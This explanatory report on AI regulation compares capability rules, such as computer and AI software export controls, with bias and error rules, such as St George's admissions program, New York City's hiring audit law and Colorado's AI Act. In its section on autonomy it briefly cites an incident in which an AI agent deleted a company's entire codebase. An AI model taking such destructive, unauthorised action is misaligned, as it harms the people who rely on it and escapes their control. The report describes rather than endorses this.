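# Have Governments Regulated AI for Being Too Capable? Capability Rules Compared with Rules on Bias and Error

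## What it means to regulate AI for being too capable

Most of the familiar reasons for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that work badly. For example, a law against hiring tools that wrongly reject women pushes employers towards tools that do the job properly. A government might also want to restrict a system for being too capable, such as a model that finds flaws in software faster than engineers can repair them. The question in this report is whether governments have restricted AI systems for that reason.

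A capability rule applies because of what a system can do, or might enable someone to do, even when it works as designed. A bias and error rule applies because a system's outputs may be discriminatory, inaccurate or unfair to the people they affect. Both kinds of rule often cover the same product. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that rules for the most advanced models generally address harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that lawmakers often add them on top of sector rules that deal with bias and exploitation, for example in housing or consumer protection. A single statute can contain both kinds, so one has to classify individual rules rather than whole laws.

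### Capability, autonomy and error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model may do much more when it can use a search engine or run code. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact definition. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task "if it 'tried'", so it can have a capability that nobody has used yet. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, either of which a capability rule can target. For example, a model that can't write malware (harmful software) by itself might still enable inexperienced programmers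 to write it.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. It is easy to mistake for capability, partly because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks (standard tests of performance), according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision. They describe five versions of one AI agent (a system that acts through software tools), all with the same model, tools and assignment, in which the user serves as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent is equally capable in each version, but in the operator version it suggests search terms while the user plans and does the research. In the consultant version, the agent plans and does the research, and checks with the user along the way. *Separating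 Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this into a procedure for organisations, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy they allow it.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using a system's capability. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario more narrowly, as one in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

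An error is an output that is false or that fails its purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as examples. Bias is a tendency to produce worse outputs for one group without justification. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats a protected group worse, either unlawfully or without justification. Bias and error usually occur together, though not always in the obvious way. If engineers train a hiring tool to predict whom managers hired in the past, and those managers preferred men, then a tool that rejects women predicts the managers' choices correctly. But a hiring tool is accurate only if it correctly predicts who would do the job well.

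### Three meanings of "too capable"

People who call a system too capable may have any of three worries in mind, and the remedies differ.

One worry is that the system gives its user dangerous power. The flaw-finding model is an example, because it does what its user asks and the user may be a criminal. The judgement is difficult because defenders want the same ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that automated discovery of software flaws could help defence more than attack, provided defenders find and patch the flaws before attackers exploit them. Whether such a model is "too" capable therefore depends on the model, who has access to it and how quickly software companies fix flaws.

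Another worry is that the system acts without a human decision, which can matter even if the system isn't powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a robotic lawn mower, which is highly autonomous but has very little other capability and is easy to control. The same document cites a July 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Part of the concern about autonomy is about error, since an agent that acts alone leaves people less time to catch a mistake. But a person may also think that a human should be answerable for certain decisions, however good the machine is.

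Another worry is that people might lose control of the system altogether. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes autonomy, intelligence and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle), and finds that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A system that is highly capable at only one task can still be easy to control. For example, a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

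Loss of control, the last of these worries, does not fit neatly under either capability or error. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes the three categories of risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which places loss of control under malfunctions, with unreliability, and places cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use. The grouping is defensible, because a system that has escaped its operators is not working as they intended. For sorting rules, though, loss of control belongs with capability. Someone can switch off a weak system that ignores instructions, so a system must be quite capable before its disobedience endangers the public.

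### Reading the reason for a rule

A statute does not come with a reliable record of why legislators wanted it. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to knowingly destroy a military draft card. O'Brien, who had burned his, argued that the law's real purpose was to suppress speech. The Court called inquiries into legislators' motives "a hazardous matter" and declined to strike down the law on that ground. This was partly because only three members of Congress had spoken on the substance of the measure, which the House passed by 393 votes to 1, and one member's reason for giving a speech may not be the others' reason for voting. The committee reports mixed two concerns, open defiance of the government and disruption of the draft. Courts do consult such statements when they interpret a law, so a stated reason is evidence of why a law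 was passed, but it is not conclusive.

Elena Kagan argued in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996) that American courts look for motives indirectly in free-speech cases. Legislatures can easily offer a pretext and judges can rarely see behind it, so courts apply objective tests to how a rule is written. Her opening example is an ordinance in St. Paul, Minnesota, against "fighting words", meaning words that by themselves injure or tend to provoke an immediate breach of the peace. The state court read the ordinance as punishing such words only when they concerned race, religion or a few other subjects. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down, even though the city could lawfully have banned all fighting words. On Kagan's reading, the choice of subjects raised the suspicion that officials disliked particular ideas. Her subject is speech, and AI law has no comparable body of cases, but what an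 AI rule covers and leaves out can also help show the reason for it.

A rule's trigger is the measurable fact that brings a system under it, such as training compute, a test result, revenue or use in hiring. Triggers can mislead, because lawmakers often cannot measure the thing that worries them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what is measurable.

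Computing power is the leading example. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that leading developers' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds, whereas regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability. This proxy is incomplete because a developer can also improve results by using more computing power at inference, when the finished model produces its answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares attaches a duty to inference.

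Testing for capability directly is also difficult. Harding and Sharadin explain that any test requires someone to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. If examiners test a model on flaws in old, well-studied programs, the result applies to new programs only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

The same problem affects the definition of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Laws define the term differently, and Anderljung and colleagues define it by capabilities that could severely endanger public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or compute. Such definitions stay current,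 but a developer could find it hard to tell in advance whether a planned model would fall under them. This may be one reason why regulations more often use thresholds of compute, revenue or spending.

Since neither speeches nor triggers settle the matter alone, a reader can put four questions to any rule:

1. What reason did the government state?
2. What triggers the rule?
3. What does the rule require?
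4. What would end the duty?

Suppose a law requires employers to audit their hiring software every year, with the stated aim of preventing unfair rejection. The law covers any software used in hiring, whether it is a large neural network or a simple scoring formula. Employers must compare outcomes for men and women and correct any unjustified gap. They can satisfy this duty by using software that treats applicants fairly, or end it by no longer using software to choose staff.

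A government might forbid a developer to sell the flaw-finding model without permission, citing the danger of cyberattacks. It would issue the order because the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in real programs during a test. The developer would have to restrict who may use the model and protect it from theft. Making the model more accurate would not end these duties, but they might end once safeguards reliably keep attackers out, or once equally good tools are so common that the restriction achieves nothing.

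### The counterfactual test

The difference in how the two duties end suggests a more general test with two questions. Would the rule still apply if the system became perfectly accurate and fair? Would it become stricter if the system became more capable?

If a hiring tool were perfectly accurate and fair, there would be nothing left to correct under the hiring law. An employer might still have to file the yearly audit, because use in hiring triggers the requirement, but the audit would find no fault and the employer could keep using the tool. The law also imposes no stricter duties when a tool judges applicants better.

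The order on the flaw-finding model gives the opposite result. Perfect accuracy would make the model more useful to an attacker because it would produce fewer false alarms, and fairness is irrelevant. If the model also learned to combine several minor flaws into a working attack, the case for restricting it would be stronger. But many rules have only one threshold, so a model already above it would face no additional formal duty. For these rules, the second part of the test has to be whether the rule covers more capable systems and exempts less capable ones.

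Both parts are necessary. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would still have a purpose if chatbots were perfectly accurate, but it is not a capability rule because it applies equally to crude and brilliant chatbots. Rules on autonomy can be harder to classify. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every payment that an AI agent makes. If lawmakers wrote it because they distrust the agent's accuracy, they would have no reason to keep it once the agent was perfect. But if they think a human being should answer for spending, their reason holds at every level of capability. The text of the law could be identical in both cases, so only the stated reason, though weak evidence, can distinguish them.

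### What counts as regulation

Governments can influence AI developers without restricting them, and the word "regulated" is too loose to show the difference. In the strict sense it covers binding law, orders and licences that limit what a developer or user may do. Anderljung and colleagues discuss means of securing compliance that run from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with power to punish, to licences for deploying or even developing a model. With reporting and prohibition added, the scale looks like this:

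| Step | What the developer faces | Does it restrict the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A promise the developer can withdraw | No |
| Reporting duty | A legal duty to inform a government or the public | No, the developer may still build and release the model |
| Binding safeguards | A legal duty to test, secure or limit the model | Yes, in how it builds or releases the model |
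| Licence | No release, sale or export without permission | Yes, until the government agrees |
| Prohibition | No lawful way to proceed | Yes |

A voluntary commitment can be strict. Bengio and colleagues describe developers' safety frameworks as typically consisting of "if-then commitments", under which a company takes set measures once its systems reach a set threshold. But if the company can rewrite the framework next year, the government has restricted nothing. A proposal, however severe, does not go on the scale until a legislature or an official adopts it. Reporting duties are harder to classify because they are legally binding and may make later restrictions easier by giving officials information they would otherwise lack. But they do not themselves restrict release, since a developer can report a dangerous capability, release the model the next day and still comply in full.

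Pre-release review, in which a government examines a model before the developer releases it, can fall at several points on the scale. It is a voluntary commitment if the developer takes part by choice, and it works as a licence if the developer must wait for approval that officials can withhold.

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, in US law, to release controlled technology to a foreign person. How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials apply it as well as on its wording. A rule that causes a delay and some paperwork when officials approve nearly every application amounts to a ban when they refuse nearly all of them.

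## Export controls on computers and AI software before 2023

Western governments restricted exports of computers because of the machines' computing power long before today's language models existed. They coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (US Export Administration Regulations 2001). CoCom had a common list of controlled goods and the power to stop a member's exports (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for the US Congress, credits CoCom with some success because Soviet-bloc technology was in a woeful state when the bloc collapsed. This is fairly weak evidence, since the Soviet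 economy had other reasons to fall behind.

CoCom covered only exports to communist countries. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all the world's supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries too. By 1991 CoCom was shortening its list of controlled goods. The Public Papers of the Presidents (1991) describe a new "Core List" of goods that kept Western military systems ahead of Soviet-based ones, a lead that had mattered in the Gulf War. The same revision lifted controls on most of the computers the United States exported, because the technology had spread so widely.

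CoCom disbanded on March 31, 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom. Members tell one another what they sell and refuse to sell, but each decides which exports to license, so one may sell what another has refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced AI models to dual-use goods.

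### Scoring computers by theoretical speed

Officials needed a number to separate the computers that worried them from the rest. US rules used "composite theoretical performance", the combined speed of all the processing elements in a machine, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measures speed, whereas a compute threshold for AI measures a total number of operations. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, cautions that a high score indicates raw power, not how well a machine will run a particular program.

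In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any export of a computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination, and officials sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, which included Canada, Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included South America and South Africa, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had one threshold for military buyers and a higher one for everyone else.
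- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, needed a licence for every computer, and officials expected to refuse it.

McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how often the government then raised the thresholds. The figures from 1996 onwards are for Tier 3.

| Year | Threshold in MTOPS | Exports above it that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Any export |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Any export |
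| 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | To military buyers, and to all buyers |
| 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | To military buyers, and to civilian buyers |
| 2000 | 28,000 | To all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 | To all buyers |
| 2002 | 190,000 | To all buyers |

The limit for a civilian buyer in China or Russia therefore rose about 27-fold in six years.

Even below these thresholds, a defence law for fiscal year 1998 required companies to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the company needed a licence. Officials also had to inspect the computers after delivery.

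It is unclear how much these controls restricted exports. In a 1999 report, GAO counted 4,092 high-performance computers that the United States had approved for export to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4 percent, required a licence. For most buyers, the rules probably meant paperwork and a short wait. But a count of approvals leaves out sales that officials refused or companies never attempted.

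Some buyers evaded the rules. After the United States had refused several exports for nuclear-related work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. American officials wanted the machines back, but after two years of negotiations Russia instead moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. Inspections also fell behind. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700, and some of the computers awaiting inspection were by then too slow to need a licence.

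### Why fixed thresholds aged

The main difficulty was that ordinary computers kept getting faster. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many of them would have exceeded the threshold the government set for military buyers in 1999, and all of them would have counted as supercomputers in 1994. The Commerce Department cited "rapid technological advances" as a reason in the Federal Register (2002) when it raised one control level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS in March 2002.

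Buyers could also link several slower computers. A 1999 report by a committee of the House of Representatives found that Chinese users were doing this with lower-end machines. A limit on each computer does little to prevent this unless officials also count how many machines a buyer has. A 1995 Stanford University study had concluded that MTOPS was a poor benchmark for export control, in part because the technology had spread around the world. The study recommended setting thresholds by the computing power that important military applications required, and admitting that some technologies could not be controlled.

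The government and its auditors disagreed about what could justify a higher threshold. The government argued mainly that if China could buy an equally fast computer elsewhere, the restriction lost American companies a sale without protecting anyone. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the president's case for raising the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS and found that it focused on availability. The 1998 law also required him to address every militarily significant use of the computers that would no longer be restricted, and the auditors did not think he had adequately justified the change. Both arguments had merit, because a computer that anyone can buy may still help to design a weapon, but a licence requirement won't keep it from a determined buyer.

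Congress was reluctant to give up export controls on high-performance computers. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending them because no meaningful standard existed, but provisions of the 1998 law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

Governments changed the metric instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into US law a formula that Wassenaar members had agreed on the year before. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, now measured computers by "adjusted peak performance" in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type). It set the new control level at 0.75. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was reporting a widespread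 belief that a single processor would reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year, and that companies could group up to eight such processors without additional know-how. A fixed threshold still went out of date as processors improved.

### A concern about rivals

Composite theoretical performance was a capability trigger by the test in the previous section. Faster computers were more likely to need an export licence, even if they never made a mistake. However, officials were worried about who would buy the computers. The same machine could go to Canada without a licence but needed one for Russia, and the export rules did not stop an American company from buying it. If officials had thought that the computer might act on its own or escape control, they would have had as much reason to worry about one in Canada.

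The buyer likely wanted the computer for military purposes. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 2000s, one speaker said the policy rested on the idea that computers with a higher MTOPS level were more useful to China for nuclear weapons work. A country that could simulate a nuclear explosion could maintain and improve its weapons without testing them.

The strength of this argument depended on whether the buyer had already tested nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that a useful simulation requires data from real nuclear tests, which few countries possess. A fast computer would therefore do little for a country that had never tested a weapon, but it could help one that had to run fewer further tests and hide its programme's progress. This supports varying controls by destination, but it doesn't justify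 any particular MTOPS limit.

### Neural computers and expert systems

All these thresholds applied regardless of what software a computer ran, so they are a precedent for restricting capability rather than AI specifically. The US control list also contained two entries that concern AI directly. One of them, entry 4A004 in Category 4 (computers) of the Export Administration Regulations, included "neural computers" in 2001, along with optical computers and systolic array computers (which pass data through a grid of simple processors).

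The definition of a neural computer in the July 2001 regulations covers computing devices built or adapted "to mimic the behavior of a neuron or a collection of neurons". The hardware must be able to change the weights and the number of connections between many components, based on previous data. Because the definition refers to hardware, it would not have covered an ordinary computer running a neural network as a program, which is roughly how AI companies train models today.

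The entry also had no minimum speed. Where a destination required a licence, slow neural computers needed one just as fast ones did, except for some shipments worth up to $5,000. Because the entry covered a type of machine at every level of performance, it fits the definition of a capability rule less well than the MTOPS thresholds do. The list gives only the general reasons "national security" and "anti-terrorism". A Japanese guide to the corresponding Wassenaar entry, *電子計算機若しくはその附属品* ("Computers or Their Accessories"), says systolic array computers are controlled because of their use in image processing, signal processing and fluid dynamics. The concern about neural computers may have been similar, since image and signal processing have obvious military uses.

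Entry 4D003 on the same US list covered some expert systems. These are programs that reach conclusions by applying stored rules to data, and they were once a leading form of AI. The entry applied only if the program, or the "inference engine" that applies its rules, had two features:

1. It had to provide rules that depended on time.
2. It had to include basic operations for handling the timing of both rules and facts.

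The list might have covered a program that tracked a changing situation and treated a radar contact from ten minutes ago differently from a new one, but it would not have covered a program that diagnosed engine faults from a fixed set of symptoms. Again, the list includes no specific reason for this distinction, but software that tracks a changing situation would be more useful to a military commander.

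The United States was therefore controlling exports of some AI software by 2001, based on what the software could do. The 2001 list does not show when officials added either entry, so we cannot tell from it whether CoCom had controlled expert systems during the Cold War.

### The encryption dispute

Encryption is the closest parallel for software. Throughout the 1990s, the US government and its critics fought over whether companies and programmers should need a licence to send encryption software abroad. A program is much easier to copy across a border than a supercomputer. Programmers can also read its source code to learn how a method works, so a ban on exporting it can look like a ban on publishing an idea. The Export Administration Regulations of 2001 addressed this objection by controlling encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system",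 regardless of any ideas the code might also communicate to foreign readers. For the same reason, the special provisions for publicly available software did not apply to it. This is an unusually explicit capability rule, because encryption software was a concern only if it could keep secrets. In 2025, officials faced the same problem of controlling something easy to copy when they turned to the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

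### The 2020 rule on geospatial software

In 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public to comment on controls for emerging technologies, and its list of candidates included AI. The request restricted nobody. A binding rule on one use of AI followed in January 2020, and it was far narrower than the list had been. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created a control with the classification 0D521. It covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs, and point clouds, which are sets of data points that map a surface. The software must do all of the following:

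1. It provides a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples of an object of interest.
2. It reduces variation between the pixels of the positive samples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from the positive and negative samples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify objects in the imagery, by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

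For example, an analyst might mark 50 trucks in a set of satellite photographs, along with some sheds that look like trucks. The software would adjust the images of the trucks, train a network on the samples and then search for trucks in new photographs. A program that did the same with a file of ready-made samples, and had no graphical interface for marking them, would fall outside the rule even if it found more trucks. The rule's criteria don't include accuracy or the amount of computing power used in training.

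*US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, presented the measure to clients as a control on AI. The rule does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence", but the software it controls is certainly AI. The stated concern is again about rivals. Items enter this series of classifications because they may give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage", or because foreign policy justifies a control. That wording applies to the whole series, so it reveals little about this software in particular. The choice of software is more informative, because finding vehicles in satellite photographs is a basic task of military intelligence. A company could still sell the software freely within the United States.

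The rule required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials decided on each application individually. The only licence exception was for shipments made by, or consigned to, a US government department or agency. The rule therefore covered more countries than the computer thresholds, which had exempted Western Europe and Japan from licensing.

The rule was also temporary. A classification in this series lasts one year, and officials can then extend it if the US government has proposed a matching control to other countries, in this case through Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended 0D521 for a year in January 2021, and its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again. Unless the bureau has since renewed the classification or moved the software to a permanent entry, the software now falls under EAR99, the residual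 category with the lowest level of control.

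## Laws against biased and wrong decisions in hiring and welfare

In the 1980s, while Western governments were restricting exports of fast computers, St George's Hospital Medical School in London was using a simple program to decide which applicants to interview. In February 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law on race discrimination, reported that the program had marked down women and applicants with non-European names.

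### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing candidates. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how staff read applications, as Lowry and Macpherson recount in *A blot on the profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Franglen analysed how the selection panel had graded past applicants, then adjusted the program until its grades closely matched the panel's. By 1979 the correlation was 90 to 95 percent, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. The application form did not state an applicant's race, but it gave a surname and a place of birth. The panel had been giving lower grades to women and to people with non-European names, so the program had to mark them down too in order to match the panel closely. As many as 60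 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race.

The program predicted the panel's choices accurately, but that did not make it accurate about who would become a good doctor.

The Commission learned of the program in December 1986 from two senior lecturers at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode* that Franglen responded to the discovery by saying, "It used to be worse". The two lecturers wrote to the Commission the next day.

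The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*. Britain needed no new law for this because its discrimination statutes of the 1970s applied whether a panel or a computer selected the students. The statutes also allowed the school to keep using a computer if it selected fairly.

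### Which hiring tools New York City's law covers

Ordinary discrimination law depends on someone noticing the discrimination, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how a program scored anyone else. New York City's Local Law 144 tries to solve this problem by making employers measure and publish the results of their hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

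The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Under New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it must also influence the decision in one of three ways:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
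2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law also applies only if a computer determined at least some of the inputs or their relative importance. It does not cover a checklist on which a manager assigns every point by hand, or software that only transcribes interviews. It might not have covered Franglen's program either, if he set all its weights himself.

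Under these conditions, the law's coverage depends on how much a tool influences a hiring decision, which suggests that the city was worried about employers relying too heavily on such tools. If two employers bought the same model and only one let its score outweigh everything else, the law would cover only that employer. Any tool that meets the definition carries the same duties, however crude or powerful the model is.

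An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool.

The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. The city does not require employers to offer an alternative, so a candidate who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

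The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is much less than an employer could lose in a discrimination lawsuit.

### How the bias audit works

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio.

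Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70.

Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate. A ratio of 0.70 is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The employer may be able to show that its criteria are necessary for the job, and a gap can also arise by chance when few people apply.

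Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio, such as 0.80, that a tool must meet. The department confirms in its *AEDT FAQ* that employers do not have to take any specific action based on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer with that result would comply with Local Law 144 by posting it.

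For tools that give scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth and nearly everyone in it is a man.

Pooling the data can also hide a gap. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* lets auditors combine applications from several employers that use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's example blurs the distinctions between positions. Here is an invented case with 100 men and 100 women applying for each of two jobs:

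| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less successful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Nurse | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths guideline for each job, in opposite directions, and looks perfectly fair when the auditor adds the jobs together.

### Whether employers complied

Five months after enforcement began, few employers appeared to be publishing audits or notices. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for them as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, the researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they verified 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

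The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that their tool doesn't count because a manager makes the final decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not be typical of lower-paid work.

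Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a posted ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.80 among 386 measurements. Auditors in a companion study reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, and its results are less favourable. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%.

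Poor audit quality is a bigger problem. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for fictitious applicants, which does not measure how the tool treats real ones. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could matter. Suppose a tool selects *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and there are *x* applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). For example, if a tool selects 38 of 100 women and 40% of men, the published ratio is 0.95. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.47, and above 1 the tool would be favouring women. On this kind of assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme,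 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report that December. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so these results don't cover employers that published none.

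The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these bias audits, reports that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But the department declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. This seems a serious gap, since applicants who never learn that a tool assessed them have little reason to complain.

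### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado tried to go further than measurement. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that made "consequential decisions" or were a substantial factor in them. These are decisions about a person's access to important things, or the terms on which they get them:

- jobs and education
- housing
- loans and insurance
- health care
- legal services and essential government services

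The main duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It applied to developers, who make the system, and to deployers, such as the employer or landlord who uses it. Reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law, means taking sensible precautions, so a developer that tested its system properly would not automatically be liable for a bias it could not have foreseen.

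Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the Act's more specific duties, including impact assessments, a risk-management programme and a report to the attorney general when a company discovered algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the rights people gained to notice, correction and appeal. If a landlord's screening software rejected a tenant because it had wrongly matched her to someone who owed rent, the landlord would have had to tell her the reasons, let her correct the record and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. This part of the Act covered mistakes whether or not they affected one group more than others.

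Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's law. Governor Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. In 2025 they could not agree on a revision, so they postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

### The federal objection and the repeal

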